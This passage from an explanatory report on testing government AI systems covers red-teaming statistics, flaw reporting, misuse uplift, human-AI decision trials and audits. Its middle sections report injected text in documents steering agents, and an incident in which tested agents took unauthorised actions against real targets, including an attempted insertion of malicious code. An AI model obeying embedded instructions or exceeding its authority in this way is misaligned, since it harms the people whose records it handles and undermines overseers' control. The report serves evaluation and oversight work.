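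Some of the 160 questions should not have counted as forbidden. One asked how the subscription model of adult websites works. In the political activities category, Chouldechova and colleagues thought an answer would clearly break the developer's policy for only one question in ten. A model that answers the other questions is helpful, but the attack success rate counts its answers as unsafe.

### What judges add to the error

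Judges can disagree because people disagree about what is harmful. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 104 research papers and found that 69 dealt only with contested risks, such as hate speech, and 19 only with risks that they expected everyone to recognise, such as leaks of private information.

Many exercises use a second AI model as the judge, since nobody can read a million answers. If *α* is the true success rate, *TPR* is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and *FPR* is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly counts, then on average

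$$\text{measured rate} = TPR \times \alpha + FPR \times (1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50 per cent and the judge classifies 80 per cent of the answers from each correctly. The measured rates are 46 and 60 per cent. This could happen if the judge recognised 76 per cent of real successes for the first system and wrongly counted 16 per cent of its harmless answers as successes, but the figures for the second were 90 and 30 per cent. A buyer would conclude that the first system was safer when the only difference was in the judge's errors.

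The error is worse for systems that rarely fail, just as wrong fraud flags can outnumber correct ones when fraud is rare. If 1 per cent of attempts truly succeed, a judge that recognises 90 per cent of real successes and wrongly counts 5 per cent of harmless answers as successes will report a success rate of about 5.9 per cent. Repeated attempts make the error worse still. If the judge's mistakes are independent, it will almost certainly count at least one of 100 harmless answers to the same request as a success.

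Attack success rates can be comparable across systems if evaluators use the same forbidden requests, number of attempts and definition of success, and check the judge separately on each system's answers. The result then applies to one defined kind of attacker. For example, an office could test how many of 200 forbidden requests a specialist can get past each vendor's assistant in three tries per request. It could then compare two vendors fairly, but would not know how many such specialists to expect.

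### Security theatre or a way to find faults

Feffer and colleagues studied six red-teaming exercises from 2024 or earlier, five by AI developers and one at the hacker conference DEF CON. Volunteers and paid crowdworkers typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task, while two developers reported six or seven months of ongoing work before release. Some testers under time pressure kept producing the same kind of harm because it was easy. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of harmful output, and none led to a decision not to release the model.

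Feffer and colleagues argue that presenting red teaming as the answer to every regulatory concern "verges on security theater". Developers can say they red-teamed a model without disclosing who tested it, for how long or what the tests left out. An internal team may also be reluctant to recommend stopping a release, and an external team usually has no power to stop one. The researchers relied on public information, so developers may have done more than they disclosed, but an agency buying a model often has little other information.

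The same study gives a good reason to continue red teaming, since in all six cases the testers found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Chouldechova and colleagues likewise do not extend their criticism to exercises that serve as an "existence proof", in which testers show that a failure can happen without trying to estimate how often. If a tester shows that one claimant's document can alter another claimant's record, the office has enough reason to fix the fault without knowing how often it occurs.

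A red team may find nothing because the system is secure, or because the team was inexperienced or short of time. A procurement contract that sets a maximum number of findings would therefore reward a vendor for hiring a weak team. It would be better to require a record of the attempts, the repairs and the retest. Feffer and colleagues also want reports to name the significant risks that the testers knowingly left unexamined, so that a buyer can test for those itself.

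### Flaw reports from outsiders

A red team works for a few weeks, but users and independent researchers keep finding faults for as long as a system is in use, and often have no obvious place to report them. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises proposals from 34 authors that include a standard report form, rewards for people who find flaws, and a central body to pass reports on to everyone affected. Developers would also promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Software companies have long had similar arrangements for security holes, but Longpre and Appel want them to cover safety and trustworthiness too. A security programme might not accept a report that an assistant writes worse summaries for claimants with limited English, for example.

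*FLARE-AI*, a follow-up paper by Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), compared 12 existing reporting systems. Only three accepted anonymous reports. One form had 7 fields and another had 53, and few systems gave guidance on evidence that is illegal to possess. Most forms didn't ask for the details a developer needs to reproduce a fault, such as the exact model version and the product through which the person used it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, whose models may have the same weakness. Attacks often transferred between models in the public competition, which suggests that this gap is serious.

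One tool for reporting flaws in AI systems requires six answers and can send the same report to several developers, security agencies and incident databases. This would suit a caseworker who finds a flaw in an assistant and doesn't know whether the vendor or the maker of the underlying model caused it. The tool doesn't store reports centrally, which reduces the risk of an attacker stealing a list of unrepaired flaws. The designers consulted 49 experts and had security researchers try early versions using real flaws, but they have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs.

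The number of reports does not measure how often a system fails, and neither does the number of red-team findings. A popular assistant may attract more reports than a worse one that few people use. Longpre and Appel recommend that a report about a model's outputs state how often the bad output appears for relevant requests, which would help the recipient distinguish a rare failure from a regular one.

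### What misuse tests measure

Misuse potential is how much a system could help someone cause harm on purpose. It depends on what the model can do, how much it adds to what the person could do without it (often called uplift), and how well its safeguards work. Researchers test each separately. For example, if someone asks a government chatbot for help forging a medical certificate, an evaluator could test capability by checking whether the underlying model can describe a convincing certificate. To measure uplift, the evaluator would compare forgeries made by people using the chatbot with those made by people using only a search engine. To test the safeguards, the evaluator would count how often the chatbot refuses such requests.

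An attack success rate measures only how often a model's safeguards fail. The danger from those failures depends on how much the model offers beyond a web search. If it offers nothing more, weak safeguards add little danger.

The best evidence on uplift in a laboratory comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them tasks that together model how a scientist produces a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to leading language models and the internet, and 76 to have the internet alone. The trial measured uplift from models without safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests). Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025,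 and the staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6 per cent). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate with the internet alone were 6.6 per cent, this interval would correspond to rates of 1.6 to about 17 per cent with language models. The trial therefore gives no evidence that the models helped people finish, but it cannot rule out that they more than doubled the completion rate.

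The interval is wide because the tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the other group to succeed. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Other results suggest that language models helped somewhat. The core task with the highest success rate was growing cells, which 68.8 per cent of the language-model group and 55.3 per cent of the internet group completed, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The language-model group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose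 this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

Language models had done well on biology benchmarks, but in this study they gave novices modest help at most. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners could not tell when an answer was wrong or did not know what to ask next. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single language model, perhaps because a video shows how to handle equipment. People who used the models more did not do better. An agency should likewise be careful with a vendor's claim that a model "knows" benefit law, because a new caseworker may be unable to use the model's answers or spot errors in them.

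The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so it doesn't measure whether a novice could carry out the whole process. It also used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. Newer models, better training or software built around a model could increase the uplift.

NIST's guidance concentrates on large-scale dangers. In July 2024, as part of its work under the executive order, NIST published a first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1). Foundation models are large general-purpose models, and "dual-use" means they can serve both harmless and dangerous ends. The draft offers guidelines for managing risks to security, the national economy, and public health or safety. Its examples include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyber attacks,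 and malicious activity that relies on deception. A benefits office can ask whether the maker of its model has assessed these risks, but it will also need to test for smaller abuses that are much more likely to occur there.

### Misuse inside an agency

Staff may use a tool for a job that nobody tested it on. Caseworkers with an assistant that summarises documents might start asking it whether a claimant seems to be lying. They may be acting in good faith, with a long queue to clear, but the office's tests of summaries would not measure the accuracy of those answers. Other staff might use the assistant to look up people they know.

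The office can measure this kind of misuse by sampling requests at random from its logs. If 40 of 500 sampled requests fall outside the tool's purpose, the rate is 8 per cent, with a margin of about 2.4 percentage points. Unlike the red team's figure, this estimates how often misuse happens in practice, because the office didn't choose requests that were likely to be bad. The logs don't cover staff who copy documents into a chatbot on their own phones, so the office would have to look for that in other ways.

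Hostile text in submitted documents is harder to detect. A language model reads a document and its instructions as text, and may treat a sentence in a claimant's letter as an order. The public competition offers the closest evidence, because participants could either address an agent directly or place text in material that it would read. These were the average success rates, in per cent:

| What the agent did | Direct requests | Text in material the agent read |
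|---|---|---|
| Disclosed confidential information | 7.8 | 29.8 |
| Produced prohibited content | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Took a prohibited action | 4.2 | 36.8 |
| All categories | 5.7 | 27.1 |

The two columns may differ partly because participants put different amounts of effort into different scenarios, so an office shouldn't expect its own agent to fail 27 per cent of the time. But the gap is large, and reading documents from strangers is most of what a benefits office would want an agent to do. A red team that only types questions into the chat window would miss attacks that arrive in those documents. The office should include uploaded forms, emails and scanned letters in the test, and check whether text in one claimant's file can affect how the agent handles another's.

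### When agents act without permission

An agent can also do damage when nobody is trying to misuse it. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge when some of them went beyond the test and targeted real people and organisations on the internet. AISI reported that this happened in 10 of 122 runs and counted 19 unauthorised actions. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes the most serious as an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, describes the attempts as unsuccessful and says the institute knows of no resulting harm.

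The ten runs make up 8.2 per cent of the total, and all ten came from two of the seven models that AISI tested. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to AISI's account as quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. The news site AlgeriaTech gives 43 runs for Mythos 5 and 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If those figures are right, Mythos 5 acted without permission in eight or nine of its runs, about one in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one or two. The other five models did so in none of their 44 runs, which by the rule of three puts the upper limit on their combined rate at about 7 per cent.

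These figures don't estimate what would happen in an office. The agents were told to break into a computer system, a task much closer to an unauthorised attack than drafting letters is. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that AISI had turned off some of the developers' safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and had deliberately given the agents internet access. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reported that neither model was on sale in the configuration AISI tested. An office's agent might therefore be much less likely to exceed its authority, but it might also have opportunities that AISI's agents lacked, such as access to payment records.

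The incident provides direct evidence about supervision. The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July because of unusual data transfers and contained it within about an hour. If specialists who expected dangerous abilities took up to three days to notice, a benefits office shouldn't count on a caseworker to spot an agent that opens the wrong files. The office needs automatic alerts, and permissions that make the worst actions impossible.

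The office can also estimate how often its own agent takes unauthorised actions. NIST's catalogue includes agent and tool abuse testing, which checks for such actions and for unsafe use of connected tools. The office could run the agent on a random sample of past cases, in a sealed copy of its systems with the same permissions as in real use, and count the runs in which it does anything outside its instructions. By the rule of three, 300 independent runs without an unauthorised action would put the upper limit on the rate at 1 per cent for cases of that kind.

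## Trials with officials and members of the public

In most government uses, an official sees an AI system's recommendation before it affects the person concerned. An agency therefore needs to know how often officials using the system decide cases wrongly. It can't work this out from the system's error rate alone, because officials overrule good advice, accept bad advice and change how they work once they have the system.

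Suppose, with invented figures, that a tool gives the right advice on 900 of 1,000 benefit claims, and that caseworkers without it decide 800 correctly. With the tool, the caseworkers overrule 90 of the 900 good recommendations and accept 70 of the 100 bad ones. They now make 160 mistakes. That is better than the 200 they would have made alone, but worse than the 100 that would result from following the tool every time. In general,

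$$\text{joint error rate} = e \times a + (1-e) \times o$$

where *e* is the tool's error rate, *a* is the share of its bad advice that officials accept, and *o* is the share of its good advice that they overrule.

These caseworkers catch 30 of the tool's 100 mistakes. To be more accurate than the tool alone, they would have to overrule fewer than 30 of its 900 good recommendations, or one in 30. An office may still want a person to decide, so that somebody can answer for the decision, but it shouldn't assume that a person makes the decisions more accurate. Both *a* and *o* depend on the office's workload, its training and how the screen presents the advice, so a vendor can't supply them and the office has to measure them in a trial with its own staff.

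A trial can also reveal changes in how people work. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, describe a workplace study in which generative AI added work and hidden friction, though managers might have expected it to free up time. Employees handled several AI tasks at once, took on a wider range of jobs and had more fragmented days.

### A randomised trial of a bail score

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge at a first hearing decides whether to release an arrested person on a "signature bond", which requires no payment, or to demand cash bail, which the person must deposit with the court before going free. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports a randomised trial by Imai and colleagues of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score meant to inform this decision. Judges received the score only in randomly selected cases.

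The difficulty with any such trial is that nobody can observe what a person who got cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Randomisation gets round part of this problem. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants (the figures are invented):

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released on a signature bond | 700 | 680 |
| Released and arrested again | 140 | 130 |
| Released and not arrested again | 560 | 550 |

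With the score, judges released ten fewer people who were arrested again and ten fewer who stayed out of trouble. Because cases were assigned at random, the two groups should contain about the same number of people who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. So judges with the score must have imposed cash bail unnecessarily on about ten more people. The researcher can calculate this difference without knowing the number of unnecessary cash bail decisions in either group.

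In a trial of this size, the 95 per cent margin on the ten fewer new arrests is about 30 in either direction, so the true effect could be anything from 40 fewer arrests to 20 more. A finding of "no clear effect" therefore rules out a large improvement but not a modest one.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports that, in the real trial, the PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. The researchers considered three outcomes: failing to appear in court, new criminal activity and new violent criminal activity. They used preliminary data, and the 2024 paper used a slightly updated version that was still interim.

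The average may have hidden differences between groups. The 2020 paper found suggestive evidence that the score made the judge more lenient towards women whatever their risk, and stricter towards men it rated as risky. The score appeared to widen an existing gap between the sexes and to have no substantial effect on racial differences. A test of the PSA alone could not have found this, because the effect comes from how the judge responded to the score.

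The researchers also calculated which decisions would minimise bad outcomes without being unnecessarily harsh. They concluded that the PSA's recommendations may be too severe unless a county puts enough weight on preventing missed court dates and new crimes. Even after a perfect trial, a county would therefore still have to decide how many people it is willing to detain to prevent one crime.

### What judges did with sentencing scores

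Risk scores had a clearer influence on judges at sentencing. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentencing in response to the scores after courts adopted them. Judges also departed from the associated recommendations in systematic ways, which suggests that they had aims besides reducing risk. The researchers detected no gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

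A judge may have a good reason to depart from a risk score. For example, a defendant's youth might raise the score, while the judge regards youth as a reason for mercy. If the agency counts every departure as an error, it will wrongly assess both the judge and the tool. It would do better to record the reason for each departure and compare results across those reasons.

In the 2019 version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac found that the scores led judges to give longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter sentences to those with lower scores, but they found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending. Judges appeared to use the scores less over time. A pilot that lasts a few weeks could easily miss such a decline and measure an effect that disappears in the second year.

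*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of this literature, concludes that AI aids have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. It separates three questions that people often confuse: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a person, and what happens when a judge uses it. A vendor's accuracy figure measures only how well the tool predicts. The review also finds large gaps in research on how judges respond to AI advice and how those responses vary between individuals and settings.

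*Triage Score* (2026) addresses all three questions with data from a single newer trial, a randomised trial of the PSA in Utah. It compares a judge alone, a judge with the score, and the score alone. No court lets the score decide alone, so the researchers have to estimate the results of that option from cases in which the judge's decision matched the score's recommendation. Those cases may be unusual. If judges release only the most promising of the defendants whom the score would release, the score will look better than it is.

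The researchers therefore adjust for all the information the judge had. Some of it is in probable-cause affidavits, the written statements that justify an arrest, and the researchers use generative AI to convert that text into a form a statistical model can use. The adjustment works only if nothing else influenced both the judge's decision and what the defendant did afterwards. Having the judge's full file makes that assumption plausible but doesn't prove it. An agency that wants to make such a comparison later has to keep everything the official saw when deciding, along with the decision.

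### How often officials are wrong without AI

Agencies seldom know the human baseline (the error rate of officials working without AI) because their records show what officials decided but not whether those decisions were correct.

Appeals can show which decisions were wrong, but only for the people who appeal. Suppose an office refuses 1,000 claims, 300 claimants appeal and 120 win. If the tribunal is always right, at least 12 per cent of the refusals were wrong. The office doesn't know how many of the other 700 were wrong, so the true share could be as high as 82 per cent. Appeals also don't reveal claims that the office wrongly approved, because the people who receive the money have no reason to appeal.

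The office can get a lower limit on its caseworkers' error rate by having two of them decide the same closed files independently. Suppose they disagree on 100 of 500 files. If the right answer to each claim is either yes or no, one caseworker is wrong on each of those 100 files. That makes at least 100 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, so their average error rate is at least 10 per cent. The true rate is higher if they also make some of the same mistakes, perhaps because both misread the same rule. To find those mistakes, the office could have a panel of senior staff decide a sample of files slowly, and treat the panel's answers as correct. This takes staff time, which an office with a backlog may be reluctant to give up.

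A trial's comparison group provides a human baseline only for what the trial measures. If the trial measures only time, the agency learns how long officials take without the tool, but not how often they are wrong.

### The Home Office's asylum summaries

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers pilots of two tools that officials used when deciding asylum claims. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool summarises interview transcripts. The Asylum Policy Search tool finds and summarises information about policy on the countries that people have fled.

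Officials in the test group reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster than those in the comparison group, a saving of 32 per cent, according to a minister's parliamentary answer republished on the website Parallel Parliament (*Asylum*, 2026). Those figures imply that a review took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. The search tool saved an average of 37 minutes per case.

Technical specialists checked every summary before an official could use it and removed the 9 per cent that were inaccurate or had missing information, according to another ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament. Officials handled the affected cases in the usual way. Among users who received the remaining summaries, 23 per cent said they weren't fully confident in them. The Home Office had not yet introduced the tool in its normal operations when the minister gave that answer.

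The specialists' check protected the asylum seekers in the pilot, but it also meant that the pilot measured how a tool, a specialist and an official performed together. If the Home Office introduced the tool without the specialists, officials would also receive the faulty summaries. If it kept the specialists, it would have to subtract their time from the saving, and 20 minutes of checking per summary would use up almost all of the 23 minutes saved.

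Because the specialists had removed the summaries they knew to be faulty, the pilot also gave officials little opportunity to show whether they could spot one. Users' confidence is a poor substitute for testing this, because the 23 per cent would include officials who wrongly doubted a good summary but not those who wrongly trusted a bad one.

None of the figures in the ministers' answers concerns the asylum decisions themselves. If a summary left out a threat to the applicant's brother and the official refused the claim 23 minutes sooner, the case would still count as a success. The campaign organisation Open Rights Group also asks how the errors were distributed by nationality and language. If the faulty 9 per cent mostly came from interviews in one language, speakers of that language would bear most of the risk. The group reports that the Home Office refused a freedom of information request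 for the prompts (the model's instructions for summarising a case).

The Home Office could use closed cases to measure the effect on decisions without endangering anyone. It could give two equal groups of officials the full transcript, with an accurate summary for one group and a summary with one important fact removed for the other. The difference between the two groups' decisions would show how often a missing fact changes the result. A third group with only the transcript would provide the human baseline.

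### NIST's pilot with ordinary users

NIST has tried to measure systems and their users together in a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, describe a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications based on language models. Each scenario was harmless but stood in for a more serious risk:

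- In TV Spoilers, the application had to discuss a series without giving away the plot. The spoilers stood in for private, proprietary or dangerous information.
- In Meal Planner, it had to respect a person's diet and preferences. This stood in for the risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias.
- In Pathfinder, it had to give accurate travel information. This stood in for the risk of a model confidently stating something false.

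NIST tested the applications in three ways. In model testing, it sent each application a fixed script. The script for Meal Planner had eight requests about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, including versions for a vegetarian, a coeliac patient and someone who wanted the food "the more raw, the better". In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people used it for a plausible task of their own, such as planning a trip, until they felt they had the information they needed. Both groups then filled in questionnaires.

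Seven annotators also read the conversations and answered set questions about them, making 1,582 sets of judgements about 508 conversations (NIST, 2025). One question was whether the application had broken a rule, either by releasing something forbidden or by withholding something permitted. The annotators answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and couldn't tell 111 times. In a separate set of judgements that NIST calls "calibrated", they answered yes 49 times and no 218 times. Counting only yes and no answers, 29 per cent were yes in the first set and 18 per cent in the second. The two sets may cover different conversations, but an agency that plans to use annotators should expect the measured rate of violations to depend partly on how it prepares them.

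### Working through a measurement tree

NIST combines all these judgements into the Contextual Robustness Index. "Contextual robustness" means that a system keeps working well in a variety of real situations. In *Branching Out*, Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) calculate the index with a measurement tree, a diagram in which each score summarises the scores below it. They convert every answer to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher numbers mean more risk. Their examples use answers from 19 field testers and 51 red teamers, and annotations of 196 sessions.

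In field testing of the meal planner, users' answers produced five scores: 1.67 for unhelpfulness, 2.03 for inaccuracy, 3.59 for incompleteness, 1.67 for dissatisfaction and 3.33 for information that conflicted with their diet. The median, the middle value when they are in order, is 2.03. Annotators who read the same kind of conversation gave higher risk scores, which averaged 3.56. The average of 2.03 and 3.56 is 2.80, the score for field testing. The calculation for red teaming is similar, and model testing has only annotators' scores because an engineer typically ran the script:

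| | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 6.30 | 3.74 | 3.56 |
| Testers | none | 3.05 | 2.03 |
| Combined | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The index is the highest of the three combined scores, so the meal planner gets 6.30. The travel planner gets 2.88 and the television application 4.29.

Using the highest score rather than the average stops good results from hiding bad ones, but it also lets a single weak test decide the result. The meal planner's 6.30 comes entirely from the scripted requests, and Greenberg and colleagues warn that the high scores there come from small samples. They suggest three possible reasons the meal planner did so much worse with the script than with people: users may have missed faults that annotators noticed, the model may handle automated requests badly, or the script may not resemble how people plan meals. The system is dangerous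 if users missed a fault involving a nut allergy, whereas an unrealistic script would make the score misleading.

Summarising the scores differently would also have changed the results, as weights can. If the index were the average of the three combined scores, the meal planner's score would fall from 6.30 to 4.16. For the television application, the field testers' scores were 5.00, 1.67, 5.00, 5.00 and 0, with a median of 5.00 and a mean of 3.33. Using the mean instead of the median would lower the index from 4.29 to about 3.55, and the index would then come from red teaming instead of field testing.

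Readers can at least trace such effects through the tree, and its lower levels would be the most useful part for a benefits office. The television application's score of zero came from a question about whether it had revealed spoilers, while annotators of the field tests scored it 3.26 for breaking its rules. An office that relied on its users to report leaks might receive no reports even when leaks had occurred.

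### What the pilot can't support

The scores can't be used to rank the three applications, because each did a different task and the index has no measure of uncertainty. Greenberg and colleagues say the trees are better suited to describing systems than to comparing them, and leave formal validation of the index to future work. The pilot's evaluators also matched the questions to the property they wanted to measure only after testing was over. An evaluator who chooses questions after seeing the data may unintentionally pick those that give a convenient answer. NIST says future evaluations may do this matching before testing.

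None of the scenarios was a government task. In TV Spoilers, NIST uses plot twists as a stand-in for private information, but a model may reveal the end of a sitcom and still protect a medical record, because its developer trained it to treat medical records with more care. A model could also withhold spoilers but disclose medical records, so the pilot does not show whether an application that passed TV Spoilers would be safe to use with claimants' files.

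NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* states that ARIA is not designed for "operational, oversight, reporting or certification purposes". A vendor that presents a good score as a certificate is therefore misusing the score. The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) aims to improve the quality of risk and impact assessments, which could eventually lead to guidelines and tools.

### Three plans for an agency's own trial

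The *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, by Jensen, Przybocki and colleagues, published by NIST in September 2026, sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation. An agency following the pilot's example would write a scenario based on its own work and define what the system may and may not do. It would then recruit testers and annotators, write their questions and build a tree. For a benefits office, the testers could be caseworkers handling invented claims, and the forbidden behaviour could include telling an eligible person not to apply.

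The second plan leaves more of the design to the agency. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced a draft framework named after TEVV (testing, evaluation, verification and validation). An agency builds its own assessment from "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to whatever it wants to measure. Public comments closed on 6 October 2026.

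The draft has four stages, which Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists:

- Articulate and organise. A benefits office might state that it wants faster decisions without more wrongful refusals.
- Define and construct. It might decide to count the bad recommendations that caseworkers accept, and design a trial with closed cases.
- Apply and measure. It runs the trial.
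- Synthesise and interrogate. It works out what the results justify, including what it failed to test.

Marks, a consultant on risk and compliance, welcomes the absence of a standard list of tests that every system must pass. He also reports that the draft warns of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure can stop being a good one when people treat it as a target. But if each agency designs its own assessment, a benefits office in one state can't easily compare its results with those of an office in another, and an agency that wants a favourable result can choose easy events.

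The third plan, from Schwartz and Waters, would move much of the work to a shared organisation, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University. Schwartz and Waters had both contributed to NIST's plans for ARIA. Thousands of people would carry out realistic tasks online with commercial AI systems and describe what happened, including when they ignored the system or gave up. A program would run the same tasks with scripted requests. If the scripted runs went well but people struggled, the difference would come from what Schwartz and Waters call "user entropy", the variety in how people phrase requests, interpret answers and adapt their work.

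FRAME would ask an agency to act as a sponsor and help design the tasks. The agency would then receive indicators such as how often people had to redo work, how success varied across languages and dialects, and how much effort people spent checking the system's output. It would not have to build its own testing operation or reveal its data. But many participants may not be officials, and harmless tasks would again stand in for high-stakes ones. Volunteers planning delivery routes, for example, may behave very differently from a caseworker with 60 claims to finish by Friday.

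Nobody appears to have shown that a good result under any of the three plans predicts less harm in use. NIST has yet to validate the index from the ARIA pilot, TEVV-Athlon is a draft with a hypothetical example, and Schwartz and Waters describe a system they are still developing. To test this, researchers could score the same kind of tool in, say, 40 benefits offices before it went live, then have independent caseworkers re-decide a random sample of each office's claims a year later. If the offices with the worst scores did not have more wrongful refusals, an agency would have little reason to pay for the scores.

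## Audits and inquiries into systems already in use

Once a system has run for a year or two, an auditor, a court or a journalist can check its real decisions against what later came to light. Such inquiries come too late for the people the system has already harmed, but they give the most direct evidence of how it behaves outside a trial, if somebody kept the right records.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

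Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let a computer system called MiDAS decide whether people claiming unemployment benefits had committed fraud. Five claimants sued contractors and officials, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how the system worked in its 2020 ruling, *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al*. MiDAS followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning, and the court called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence".

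When an employer's wage records conflicted with a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to reply if they had chosen electronic notices and 14 if they used the post. If a claimant did not reply in time, the rules required a finding that they had deliberately misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant indicated that any false information was unintentional. MiDAS could not assess intent, which separates fraud from a mistake. The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of two to four times the amount, and could take it from tax refunds and wages.

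The agency later reviewed these findings itself. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the agency found no fraud in 20,965 of the first 22,427 cases, or 93 per cent. The press repeated that figure widely, but the rate was lower in the completed review, which covered 62,784 findings that claimants had not appealed. According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the unemployment agency reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone, and 44 per cent of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator. In total, it withdrew about 44,000 accusations, or 70 per cent.

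A reversal did not always mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money. In most of these cases people had received too much but had not intended to cheat. Others resulted from how the agency had counted wages. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report on the cases with some staff involvement, attributes 72 per cent of the reversals to averaging wages over a quarter. Suppose someone earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter, lost the job and claimed benefits for the other nine weeks. Averaging gives $400 for every week, so the person seems to have worked while claiming. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. The agency then reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Employers often failed to do so, and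 some of the people the agency cleared may therefore have cheated.

A test before launch could have exposed both faults. A tester could have posed as a claimant who had moved and never saw the questionnaire, or as the worker in the example above. The agency could also have run its rules on a few hundred old cases that examiners had already decided. A consulting firm recommended that MiDAS only propose decisions for an examiner to review, but it also recommended averaging wages when an employer did not respond. Another fault would have been harder to catch with invented cases. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that records obtained by the Detroit Free Press point to a failure in importing data, so that MiDAS often accused people without all the information it needed. To find this fault, the agency would have had to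 test the system with its real data connections.

Reviewers could measure the scale of the errors because the agency had kept its case files and a log of each step. The word "batch" appeared in the log beside every step that the computer had taken automatically, so a reviewer could separate the computer's decisions from those of staff. A state official who had reviewed one claimant's file testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings, but the court noted that "batch" appeared beside the decisive steps, which had taken place within several seconds.

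### Nine algorithms in the Netherlands

The Michigan review counted wrong decisions, but government auditors more often examine whether an organisation has its system under control. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (May 2022) reported that three of nine algorithms met all the court's requirements. According to the full report in Dutch, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), the auditors asked about governance, the model and its data, privacy, IT management and ethics. They interviewed staff and studied documents to see how one of the nine, a risk model for business support payments, fitted into officials' work.

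Seven of the nine systems were technically simple. They included decision trees for housing benefit and state pensions, and a program that matched traffic fines to number plates. The two complex ones were an image recognition system that checked passport photographs and a police system that learned from data to forecast where and when crime was likely. Four of the simple systems made decisions automatically for at least some applications, but neither of the complex ones did.

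Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The office responsible for passport photographs had outsourced its algorithm and could not independently verify that it judged picture quality correctly. The auditors warned that this could lead to discrimination. The police did not check their forecasts for bias. Anyone could have found most of these faults before launch by asking who was responsible for what, though to check the photograph system, the office would have needed a contract that gave it the necessary access.

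The audit did not produce error rates. The system that helps decide whether people are medically fit to drive met every requirement, but the audit does not show how often it wrongly flags applicants as possibly unfit. The auditors also deliberately chose systems that affected many people and that they thought most likely to have problems, so the result does not mean that two-thirds of all Dutch government algorithms are deficient.

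The police forecasting system shows how long a fault can persist after an audit. The police used it nationwide from 2017 until December 2025. They concluded that its value was unclear because it had "no clear goals or measurable success criteria", according to NL Times' *Dutch police discontinue controversial crime-predicting algorithm CAS*. Without such criteria, a test before launch could have measured the accuracy of the forecasts but could not have shown whether it justified using the system.

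### Rotterdam and Amsterdam

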